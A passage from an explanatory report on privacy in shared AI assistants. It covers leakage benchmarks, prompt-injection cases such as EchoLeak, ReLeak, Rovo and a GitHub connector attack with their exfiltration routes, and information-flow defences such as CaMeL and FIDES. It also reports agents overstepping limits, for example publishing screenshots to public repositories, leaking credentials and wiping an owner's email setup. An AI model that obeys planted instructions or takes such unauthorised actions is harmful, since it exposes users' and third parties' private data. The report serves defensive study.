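Ruzzetti and colleagues then gave the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was taking part and who already knew the secret. The Llama models often lost track of the participants. The stronger models usually kept track of them, but either misjudged what was appropriate for the whole group or answered all the simpler questions correctly and leaked the secret anyway. Earlier benchmarks found a similar gap in agents with one user, which could recognise a fact as private and still disclose it.

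Wang and Jiang (2026) found a less consistent effect in *AgentSocialBench*. They tested eight models on more than 300 scenarios in which agents acted for different people. Without privacy instructions, agents leaked an average of 11% of private items in settings with three or more participants, compared with 36% in settings with two. Agents competing for something, such as a job, revealed little about their own users. Leakage was highest when one user's specialised agents worked together, for example when a health agent briefed a social agent that was planning a hike.

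The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ruzzetti and colleagues changed only the audience, so their comparison is better evidence of what a larger audience does. Wang and Jiang compared different situations, and their results suggest that the type of task can matter more than the number of people.

Wang and Jiang also found that teaching agents to describe private facts vaguely sometimes made them mention those facts more often. An agent that would have said nothing about someone's diet might, after the instruction, tell a friend that the person "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". Outright disclosures fell, but hints increased, and in some settings the total rose. Some of the phrases the benchmark counted as partial leaks used the kind of wording its own instructions had recommended. Still, the finding applies to Sam. "Sam isn't free at 10" is better than "Sam has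 a health matter at 10", which still reveals that the reason is medical.

### Taking access decisions away from the model

Ordinary software could keep track of who may see what if a model can't be trusted to do so. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that works in four steps. A program first looks up each user's permissions. A second component decides whose instructions take priority and whether to grant or refuse each request. The model then writes to each user separately, without seeing the other users' conversations. Finally, a program searches each reply for protected text that the recipient isn't allowed to see, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any.

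On the access-control part of Muses-Bench, this system scored 100% for privacy with all four models that Fan and colleagues tested. With a DeepSeek model, the share of authorised users who got what they needed also rose from 59.7% to 98.9%.

The perfect privacy score follows almost directly from the design, because the benchmark counts a leak when a reply contains a protected piece of text, and the final program blocks replies that contain those same pieces. The improvement in service is more informative, since it suggests that models become less likely to turn away legitimate users when they deal with one person at a time.

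Like a list of sensitive types, the method works better for the vendor's access key than for Sam's appointment, because the assistant could write that Sam was "at the hospital" without using any phrase on the list. Somebody also has to declare in advance which text is protected and who may see it. Software can apply the employer's decision about Frank's access more reliably than a model can, but the employer still has to make it.

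### Whether seniority should give access

Suppose Frank asks the shared assistant why Sam was away on Thursday. Dana knows the reason, and the assistant has the information too. Frank is senior to everyone else who uses the assistant.

There is a case for telling Frank, who is responsible for the team's work and has to arrange cover when people are absent. A rule based on rank would also be easy to apply, since the employer already has an organisation chart. The rule would be roughly right for some information. The lowest acceptable price, for example, belongs to the employer, which acts through its managers, so a sales manager would normally be entitled to see it.

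But rank is a poor guide to who should receive personal information. Frank needs to know that Sam is away and perhaps for how long, but he doesn't need the medical reason. He can also do more harm with it than Dana can, because he influences Sam's pay and promotion. Sam would probably stop telling Dana such things if telling her meant telling Frank. The GDPR's restrictions on health data also make no general exception for senior staff.

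Muses-Bench tests whose instructions take priority separately from who may see restricted information. Its first scenario ranks users, while its second gives each restricted resource its own list of permitted users, regardless of rank. An HR director on the list can therefore see salaries that a chief executive who isn't on it can't. Yang and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a setting for the test, not a recommendation. In real use, they would base authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and they warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce imbalances of power.

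Models may favour senior people even without such a rule, as Fu and colleagues' results for messages to superiors suggest. To test whether job titles influence models, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, often an intern, and told the models that authority depended on responsibility for the task. Three of the four models performed as well as before, but the share of requirements that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out correctly fell by 6.7 percentage points. The test covered instructions, not disclosure, but it suggests that employers should state their access rules explicitly rather than rely on a model to infer them from titles.

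Frank's seniority is a good reason for the assistant to follow his instructions when they conflict with Dana's, but his access to Sam's information should depend on what his job requires and what Sam has agreed to. The same limit has to apply to changing the rules, because otherwise Frank could add himself to the list of people allowed to see medical reasons whenever he wanted to see Sam's.

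## What do prompt injections and accidental leaks show about who controls disclosure?

Frank would be misusing authority he already has. People with no authority over the assistant can also influence what it discloses, because it reads text they write. If a client's email to Dana included a request to her assistant, and the assistant obeyed it, the client would have made a decision that belonged to Dana, her employer or Sam.

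Security researchers have shown that prompt injection attacks work against many commercial products. Agents have also published private material when nobody was attacking them.

### Requests and instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written program may paste a visitor's text straight into a query, where the database can run it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. They can't easily do the same for a language model, which receives instructions and outside text as one sequence of ordinary language.

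An office assistant has to act on some of the requests it reads, so it can't rely only on telling instructions from data, as the comparison suggests it could. When Dana asks her assistant to handle the client's email, she wants it to consider the new time the client proposes, so in effect she has delegated a little authority to the client. That authority doesn't extend to deciding what else the assistant sends. If the email also asked for the employer's lowest price, the assistant should decline or check with Dana, even though both requests came from the same person in much the same words.

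In a prompt injection, the agent treats text from someone with no right to instruct it as if a principal had written or approved it. An attacker can encourage this mistake by forging the approval. In Willison's example, the sender of an email falsely tells Willison's assistant that Willison agreed to the request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give tool output no authority of its own, but a model can fail to follow those rules.

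Norm Hardy described a similar failure in ordinary software in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which turns code into a form that a computer can run, had permission to write in a directory where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

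In a prompt injection, an outsider gives an agent instructions, and the agent carries them out with its user's access. Ordinary access controls check whether the user has permission. If an attacker gets Dana's assistant to open her calendar, the controls allow it because Dana may open it herself.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The attacker needs all three because the untrusted content carries instructions to the agent, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside communication delivers it.

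Dana's assistant meets all three conditions with her email account alone. The account contains private messages, anyone who knows her address can email her, and the assistant can send replies. Her employer could remove one of the conditions, but an assistant that can't read clients' emails or can't answer them would be of little use to a sales team.

An agent that meets the conditions is exposed to theft, but the theft may not happen, since the model may ignore the planted text. Willison points out that a company can repair its own product but cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources. A user who combines tools can also put other people's information at risk. If an assistant could read private notes and send messages but saw no outside text, Dana might meet the remaining condition by connecting a tool that reads web pages. She would be exposing Sam's appointment as well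 as her own information, probably without realising it.

### Four attacks

In each of the cases below, researchers planted the text to demonstrate a weakness. Two cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Another involves GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories, describe problems in "issues" and propose changes to the code in "pull requests". The fourth involves Rovo, an agent for Atlassian's workplace software.

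| Case | Whose information | Where the researchers planted the text | How the information left | Who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Copilot (2025) | The employee's and the employer's, along with messages from other people | An email from outside the company | The address of an image that the employee's browser loaded | Microsoft |
| GitHub connector (2025) | The owner of private repositories | An issue in a public repository | A public pull request | No single company, though users could narrow the agent's access |
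| Rovo (2026) | The employer's work tickets and internal documents | A file that the user uploaded | A web address that Rovo opened | Nobody, by the time the researchers published |
| ReLeak, in Copilot (2026) | Anything the employee had permission to open | An email from outside the company | An image, a document that Copilot created, or code that it ran | Microsoft |

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the work of Aim Labs, a security research team. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the outsider's email. As far as the team knew, neither an administrator's settings nor anything the employee did could have prevented the theft. Dana and her employer would have had the right to forbid such a disclosure but no means of stopping it.

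Ravia calls this a "scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead a model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to relate to privileged data from inside it. Applied strictly, this principle would stop Dana's assistant from checking her calendar to answer the client. The exception for explicit consent would allow the check, but somebody then has to decide how much Dana consented to when she said "handle this".

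The GitHub attack, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, used a connector, software that lets an agent use someone's GitHub account. Willison observes that the connector met all three conditions, because it could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests. The user's account permitted each of these actions. Invariant Labs therefore argued that the fault lay in how people build agent systems and not in the connector's code, and it suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would leave the decision to the user, who may not realize they have to make it.

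Atlassian gave administrators a setting that turns off web search for the whole organisation. According to *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, the attack worked even with web search off, because the setting did not disable a separate tool for opening web pages. An administrator who used the setting would reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside websites. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May, sent follow-up messages for more than two months, and then published its account while Rovo was still vulnerable.

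The researchers behind EchoLeak now work for Cato Networks as Cato AI Labs, and in December 2026 they announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), all three began with an email. The data left in different ways. In one attack, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained private data. In another, Copilot created a document containing a link, and Microsoft's own background software followed the link. In the third, the researchers got past the restrictions on Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an area that is supposed to have no network connection.

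An attentive employee would have had little chance of catching these leaks. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the document attack sent data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. He also notes that Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the code interpreter's isolated area. An employer that relied on this guarantee would have been wrong about its assistant through no fault of its own.

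### Closing routes

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found similar weaknesses by June 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. This repair is sensible because it stops an attacker from receiving the data, but it does not make the model better at recognising who may instruct it.

The history of Copilot shows the limits of that approach. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted in June that it had been fixed. Researchers then found two attacks that needed one click from the victim: Reprompt, which targeted the personal version of Copilot and was patched by Microsoft in January 2026, and SearchLeak, which targeted the business version and became public that June. The Next Web sees a pattern across all three attacks, with prompt injection making familiar web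 vulnerabilities dangerous again. ReLeak followed six months later. Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each became another way for data to leave.

Even if Microsoft eventually closed every unintended route for disclosure, Dana's assistant would still have to send email. If an outsider could persuade it to put Sam's appointment in an ordinary reply, there would be no faulty image or link to fix.

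Microsoft made the ReLeak repairs on its own servers between 17 September and 15 November 2026, so customers had nothing to install but depended entirely on Microsoft for the fix. Rovo's users depended on its vendor in the same way and, according to PromptArmor, were still waiting for a fix. In practice, the company that builds an agent's routes to the outside world may have more control over disclosure than anyone with a claim on the information.

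Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Ravia's article, for example, recommends Aim Labs' own product. However, Microsoft repaired the flaws, which strongly suggests they were real. Severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, can differ between assessors and change on review. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft still labelled it critical. The score for ReLeak's code-interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review.

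Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak. But victims of such attacks may see nothing unusual. PromptArmor found that a user who returned to the Rovo chat saw sensible suggestions about work tickets and no trace of the theft. These cases show that outsiders could have taken the data, but not how often anyone does.

### A memo that invents a requirement

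An outsider can also influence disclosure without giving the agent a new task or recipient. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the planted memo left the agent's task and tool unchanged and only presented the invented customer's four protected details as required. At the mildest level of pressure, there was no memo, only blank fields for the details. At stronger levels, the memo presented leaving them out as an obstacle to the product's launch, and at the strongest it included a claim that a compliance manager had overridden the privacy policy.

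Dong and colleagues define a violation formally. Let d be a piece of information, s its source, p the purpose of the action, r the destination and f the field of the tool call that the model fills in. A violation occurs when

present(d) and generated(d, f) and not allow(s, d, p, r, f).

A violation occurs when the model puts information from its context window in a field and the trusted policy does not allow that combination of source, information, purpose, destination and field. Only that policy determines what is allowed. If the writer of a memo claims that a form requires a customer's income, the claim does not affect whether sending the income is a violation.

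The share of sessions with a leak fell from 66.7% when the model saw no privacy rule to 26.7% under the strictest rule. Grouping the models by developer shows which developers' models account for the drop.

| Privacy rule in the model's instructions | All five models | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 sessions | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
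| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The entire decline came from the DeepSeek models. The three Claude models together leaked as often under the strictest rule as with no rule. Depending on the model, a firmly worded policy could therefore have no effect on an employer's leaks or reduce them by much more than the overall figures suggest. An employer that saw only those figures might expect the policy to more than halve its leaks.

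The sample is too small to rank the models. Each was tested in only six sessions per rule, so a single session changes a model's rate under that rule by 16.7 percentage points. Dong and colleagues give a confidence interval of 14.2% to 44.4% for the 26.7% figure. The lowest overall rate, 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, is also misleadingly low because the researchers could extract a usable tool call from only 14 of its 24 sessions and looked for leaks only in those calls. Five of the 14 contained a leak, or 36%. The Claude models also belong to an older generation.

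Still, all three Claude models broke the strictest rule at least once, even though it left no doubt about who had authority. The rule named the details, the purpose and the destination, and it took precedence over any memo.

A person who read only the models' explanations would have missed many of the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without mentioning that they were making an exception to a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the conflict much more openly but leaked the most. Dong and colleagues separately tested whether the DeepSeek models let a customer's income influence another field without copying it, and found no evidence that they did.

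### Leaks without an attacker

Accidental leaks need only two of Willison's conditions, private data and a way to send it out. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI laboratory. Some showed customers' billing records or unreleased features.

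Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains how this happened. Developers often ask an agent to change a program and show how it looked before and after. The agents submitted their work as private pull requests, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to these. A person could drag the images into a browser, but the agents created new public repositories, put the images there and linked to them from the pull requests. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory and recorded an agent explaining that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo".

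The developers had authority to request the screenshots, and their accounts had permission to create public repositories, but neither fact meant that they had approved publication. They wanted a few colleagues to see the screenshots, but the agents made them visible to everyone. In terms of contextual integrity, the agents changed only the recipients.

The leak also left employers with less control over the images. Glow says 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username. A company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed these, and it would normally have had to ask the employee to delete the images. Common scanning tools were little help because they search text for passwords and do not read screenshots.

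Glow, a security company, produced these figures itself. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, and Heaton repeat them, so neither independently confirms the count. The total counts public images and doesn't measure how many strangers viewed them or how many contained anything harmful. The mechanism is better established than the scale because Glow reproduced it.

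Agents have mishandled credentials in a similar way. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the variables stored on the computer, which often include the keys programs use to log in to other services, and leaked working passwords. A human reviewer might also have looked there, but would probably have searched only for the missing value.

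In both cases, the agent couldn't do the task in the usual way, so it found another way that the computer's permissions allowed. Similarly, if Dana's assistant couldn't attach her calendar to an email, it might put the calendar on a public web page and send the client a link, even though Dana had asked only for a convenient way to choose a time. Sam's appointment would then be public without any outsider having tried to learn about it.

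### People who are not the owner

Some leaks fall between attacks and accidents because someone openly asks for the information. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, stored files and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner, but 20 AI researchers could interact with the agents over two weeks, some helpfully and some trying to cause trouble.

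In one case, a researcher asked an agent belonging to someone else for the social security number in one of its emails. The agent refused, but when the researcher asked it to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number, the bank details or the medical information. It had recognised the number as sensitive when asked for it directly, but not when it was part of a longer message. In another case, a non-owner's request to an agent produced a list of 124 email records.

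The agents could also misidentify their owner. An impostor changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. An agent noticed the deception in a channel where it already knew the owner's account, but accepted the impostor in a new private channel. The agent was right that the owner could instruct it, but it identified the owner by a display name, which anybody could choose.

An agent can also harm one person while trying to protect another's secret. In one case, a non-owner told an agent a secret and later asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its email setup, which damaged the owner's system and left the original message on the mail provider's server. The non-owner had a reasonable claim to confidentiality, but that did not entitle them to disable the owner's email.

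Shapira and colleagues describe 11 selected cases and do not estimate how often agents behave this way. Several researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and newer models are now available. The cases are useful mainly because many of the requests reached the agents directly, in ordinary conversation. The agents often identified the person they were talking to as someone other than their owner but had no clear limit on what they should do for that person, so the problem was not always that they mistook a document for an instruction.

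The limit is hard to set because an agent that ignored everyone except its owner would be useless for many jobs. Dana's assistant should tell the client when she is free. The client cannot instruct the assistant, but that doesn't determine what else a client may learn by asking, so Dana's employer would have to specify it.

### Broken rules and missing rules

Nobody disputes that EchoLeak was a breach. The outsider had no right to instruct Copilot, the employer had not agreed to release the data, and Microsoft had built defences against such attacks. The remaining problem was how to make the software enforce a rule that everyone accepted. It would not have helped if employers had stated the rule more clearly, because the failure was in a system they did not control.

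In the case of the published screenshots, employers surely expected their staff to keep internal work private, which Glow calls common sense. But apparently nobody had turned that expectation into a limit on what the agents could do. A ban on creating public repositories would have stopped these leaks, but it would also have stopped programmers from publishing their work deliberately, so each employer has to decide who may approve publication and for which material.

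Dong and colleagues' experiment contains both situations. When the models were shown no privacy rule, the researchers' hidden record still classified the four details as prohibited, so the models broke a rule they could not have known. The 20 leaks without a visible rule resemble the screenshots, although most of the sessions included a memo that pushed the models towards disclosure. The 40 leaks under a visible rule are closer to EchoLeak. An employer could reduce the first kind of leak by writing a policy, but would still have to deal with models that do not follow it.

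A leak can also happen when a rule is clear but the software enforces only part of it. The administrator who turned off web search for Rovo had the authority to do so, but Atlassian's setting blocked searching and still let Rovo open pages. The model's susceptibility to manipulation was only part of the fault, because the software also gave the administrator less control than the setting's label suggested.

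Which incidents become public also depends on who is looking for them. Security companies look for losses that their clients, mostly businesses, would pay to prevent. Glow counted the organisations whose developers had published screenshots, but not the customers whose billing records appeared in them. Those customers had a claim on the information and may never learn that it was public.

Sam is even less likely to appear in such a report. If an outsider used a planted email to steal Dana's calendar, her employer would call it an attack and demand a fix. If her assistant told the client about Sam's medical appointment because the explanation seemed helpful, Dana might be satisfied, the client might be sympathetic, and the software would have worked as intended. Nobody would record it as a leak unless Sam found out and complained.

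## Can each owner's rules be attached to information and enforced outside the model?

An assistant that tells the client about Sam's medical appointment may be working as its makers intended. The employer could still prevent the disclosure if its software recorded who may learn about the appointment and refused to send that information to anyone else, whatever the model wrote. Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how it works for agents. Each piece of data carries a label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent uses several pieces of data to produce something, the software gives the result a label that keeps all their restrictions. Before every tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

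*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) points out a weakness in access control. If one person lets another read some data, access control gives the first person no say over how the second distributes it.

Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source, so software can stop a stranger's text from triggering an important action. But Sam's claim depends on the label's list of permitted readers.

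### The decentralised label model

In earlier systems with labels, only a program that everybody trusted could loosen a restriction. Myers and Liskov let each party set a policy for its own data, so that their model would work for people who don't all trust the same authority. They call these parties "principals", a word they use more broadly than AI developers do, to cover anyone whose information the system protects. In this model, Sam can own a policy that binds Dana's assistant even though he can't instruct it.

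A label is a set of policies, each written as an owner followed by the readers that the owner permits. For example, the label

{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}

means that owner o₁ permits readers r₁ and r₂, while owner o₂ permits r₂ and r₃. Only r₂ may read the data, because only r₂ is on both lists. In general, the permitted readers are the intersection of all the owners' lists. Someone who owns no policy in the label imposes no restriction.

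Four rules govern what a program may do with labelled data:

- **Combining.** If a program derives a value from data labelled L₁ and L₂, the result keeps every policy from both, so its label is L₁ ∪ L₂.
- **Restricting.** Any program may make a label stricter, for example by removing a reader or adding a policy.
- **Declassifying.** A program may add readers to an owner's policy, or remove the policy, only if it has authority to act for that owner. The other owners' policies stay in force.
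- **Sending.** A program may send data through a channel, such as an email or a printer, only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader.

"Acting for" someone means having all of that person's powers. If A may act for B and B may act for C, then A may act for C. Anyone who may act for a permitted reader also counts as a permitted reader.

*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, by Myers and Liskov, gives the example of Bob, who prepares his tax return with a program he doesn't trust. His tax data has the label {Bob: Bob}, which means that Bob set the policy and it allows only Bob to read the data. The firm that supplies the program has a secret database of ways to reduce tax, labelled {Preparer: Preparer}. Any figures computed from both have the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, and nobody can read them because no reader is allowed by both policies.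 The program runs with the firm's authority, so it can remove the firm's policy from the finished form and let Bob see it. It can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his data to the firm.

This example shows why the model keeps a separate list for each owner. A single merged list would record that Bob couldn't read the form, but not that only the firm could change that. The protection also depends on a computer that enforces the rules. If Bob completely controlled the machine, he could copy the database.

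### Dana's draft as sets

Suppose the client's email also asks for a quotation, and the assistant writes a single reply using both Sam's appointment and the employer's lowest acceptable price. Sam allows only Dana to know about the appointment, and the employer allows only Dana and her manager, Frank, to know the price. The labels are:

- appointment: {Sam: Sam, Dana}
- price: {Employer: Dana, Frank}
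- draft: {Sam: Sam, Dana; Employer: Dana, Frank}

The permitted readers of the draft are

{Sam, Dana} ∩ {Dana, Frank} = {Dana}.

Sam can't read the draft because of the price, and Frank can't read it because of the appointment. Emailing it to the client would add a reader who isn't in the set {Dana}, so the software blocks the email. Even if the employer removed its own policy, the client still wouldn't be on Sam's list. Dana can't authorise the email either, because she can read both facts but owns neither.

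Now suppose the assistant writes only that Sam is "unavailable 10 to 11". It derives that phrase from the calendar note, so the phrase starts with the note's label, even though it leaves out the medical reason. Someone with Sam's authority has to declassify it. Sam could do this once for all his appointments by letting the calendar program release his busy hours, without the reasons, to colleagues and clients. The phrase would then have the label {Sam: Sam, Dana, Frank, Client}.

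| What the draft uses | Readers Sam allows | Readers the employer allows | Readers both allow | Can it go to the client? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and price | Sam, Dana | Dana, Frank | Dana | No |
| Appointment only | Sam, Dana | Anyone | Sam, Dana | No |
| "Unavailable 10 to 11" and price | Sam, Dana, Frank, client | Dana, Frank | Dana, Frank | No |
| "Unavailable 10 to 11" only | Sam, Dana, Frank, client | Anyone | Sam, Dana, Frank, client | Yes |

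The assistant can therefore move the meeting on its own, as long as it doesn't use the lowest price when working on that email. To send a quotation, it would need the employer to release the offered figure, because an offer calculated from the lowest price is subject to the employer's policy even if the email never mentions that price.

### If the employer may act for Sam

Suppose the system also records that the employer may act for Sam. The labels and the intersection stay the same, but an assistant running with the employer's authority can now remove Sam's policy as well as the employer's. The assistant can then send the client the whole draft, including the medical reason. The employer can also read about the appointment without declassifying anything, because it can act for Sam, who is a permitted reader. Frank can too, if he may act for the employer.

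The mathematics does not rule this out. Myers and Liskov's example includes a manager who can act for two employees, Amy and Bob, and that arrangement would be sensible for a sales report that Sam wrote at work. It is much harder to defend for information about his health, which the GDPR does not let an employer treat as its own concern. Their model can guarantee that nobody exceeds their recorded authority, but somebody has to decide what authority each party should have.

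Myers and Liskov allow only someone who can already act for Sam to let another party act for him, so the employer can't appoint itself. In an office, however, the employer's administrators would probably create Sam's account and could give the employer that authority before he first logged in.

Sam could instead have two roles, one for his work and one for his private life, with the employer able to act only for the first. Myers and Liskov describe a user, Carl, with separate roles as a manager and a doctor, partly to keep information from leaking between his jobs. They also suggest splitting the power to act for someone into narrower powers, such as reading and declassifying. Somebody would still have to decide which of Sam's roles owns an appointment about his health that falls in working hours.

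### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies similar ideas to agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection. It divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The first sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts what the plan needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

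For example, the plan might be to read a channel's messages, find Bob's address in them and send him a note about a meeting. An instruction planted in the messages could make the second model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. To deal with wrong values, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that allows or denies the call.

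CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in four simulated settings. They reported that it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL applies its policies only when the agent calls a tool, so the agent can do a lot of work before the interpreter blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the plan before any tool runs and returns any fault to the model for repair. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points to another weakness: CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

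*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses a single planning model and labels everything that model reads. If a tool result would tighten the restrictions on the model's context window, FIDES can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to forward the contents without reading them itself. If the next step depends on the contents, the model can query a second, isolated model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

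Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can still do more work under them.

| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
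| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. Both models are now old, and the drop in completion might be smaller with a current one. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks involved opening a file and obeying the instructions inside, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

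FIDES guarantees only that protected data does not pass directly into a forbidden call. An observer could still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Suppose the assistant may send the client either of two harmless messages and picks one based on whether Sam is ill. Neither message contains the secret, but a client who knew how the assistant chose could work it out. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows because doing so would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

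### Whose permission FIDES needs

Confidentiality labels in FIDES can list permitted readers, and they combine by intersection as in Myers and Liskov's model. Microsoft gives an example much like Dana's. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, one from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the readers

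{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, it could.

But these labels don't record owners, so they don't show who is entitled to add a reader. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel decides this by where the instruction came from. If no untrusted text has influenced the call, the policy allows the message, even if some members of the channel are not permitted readers. If untrusted text may have influenced the call and some members are not permitted readers, the software asks the user. Costa and colleagues justify policies of this kind on the grounds that a disclosure ordered in a trusted setting can be assumed to be intentional.

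That protects Dana from a client who plants instructions in an email, but it doesn't stop Dana from disclosing Sam's information. If she told the assistant to post the reason for his absence in a channel that included the client, the sample policy would either let the message through or ask her to confirm it. Her right to instruct the assistant would then include the right to release Sam's information. Myers and Liskov's model keeps those two rights separate. The employer could write a stricter policy, but the software would need a record that the appointment was Sam's.

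Some of this technology is already available to developers. Microsoft (2026) included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub so that GitHub's connector can label what it retrieves as coming from a public or private repository. A policy based on those labels would block the 2025 attack on the connector, in which a stranger's issue led an agent to publish information from a private repository.

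### Checks before reading and before sending

Privacy Conductor, which Thornton and colleagues tested on clinic documents, runs its check earlier. A program between the model and the document store compares the document's label with the requester's role and, in most cases, their relationship to the person concerned. A doctor can open a patient's chart only if the policy links that doctor to that patient. The wording of the request has no effect on the check, so a persuasive prompt cannot get a file released.

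With labels written by people, the program matched its policy on all 2,520 combinations of requester and document, permitting 259 and refusing 2,261. This confirms that the researchers built the program correctly, since they checked it against the same policy it was enforcing. When models wrote the labels, the program wrongly released between 9 and 64 documents and wrongly refused between 26 and 100 requests, depending on the model. Thornton and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an assistant could complete behind the program, but wrongly refusing 100 of the 259 requests the policy allows would be a serious obstacle at a clinic.

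Privacy Conductor is a careful form of access control that, in its designers' words, "governs delivery, not utterance". Because Dana may see Sam's appointment, Privacy Conductor would give her assistant the calendar note, but it wouldn't control the email that followed. It also labels whole documents, so it couldn't release the hour Sam is busy while withholding the reason.

Dong and colleagues propose a check after the model has written a tool call and before the software runs it. The software, not the model, supplies the purpose and the destination, and the check looks for protected values in each field. It can block the call, remove a value or ask for confirmation. Confirmation covers only the exact call the person saw, so the agent can't get approval for one message and send another.

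In a test on 12 invented sessions, the check blocked all 21 prohibited calls and ran all three permitted ones. This shows the mechanism works as designed, but the researchers replayed stored calls to a dummy destination and did not measure the effect on an agent's work. The check recognises exact copies and conversions that somebody has registered, such as turning an income into a "premium" customer tier, but like the text search in Harness-MU, it would miss a paraphrase. FIDES avoids this weakness because its labels stay on text the model has reworded.

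### Labels that spread

Labels that survive rewording also end up on text that doesn't need them. Once Dana's assistant has read Sam's note, the software can't easily determine which of the assistant's later sentences the note influenced. To be cautious, it can apply Sam's policy to everything the assistant writes from then on, including an order for office stationery. Researchers call this label creep. Each document the assistant reads can shorten the list of people allowed to read its output but never lengthen it, so after enough documents there may be no permitted readers left.

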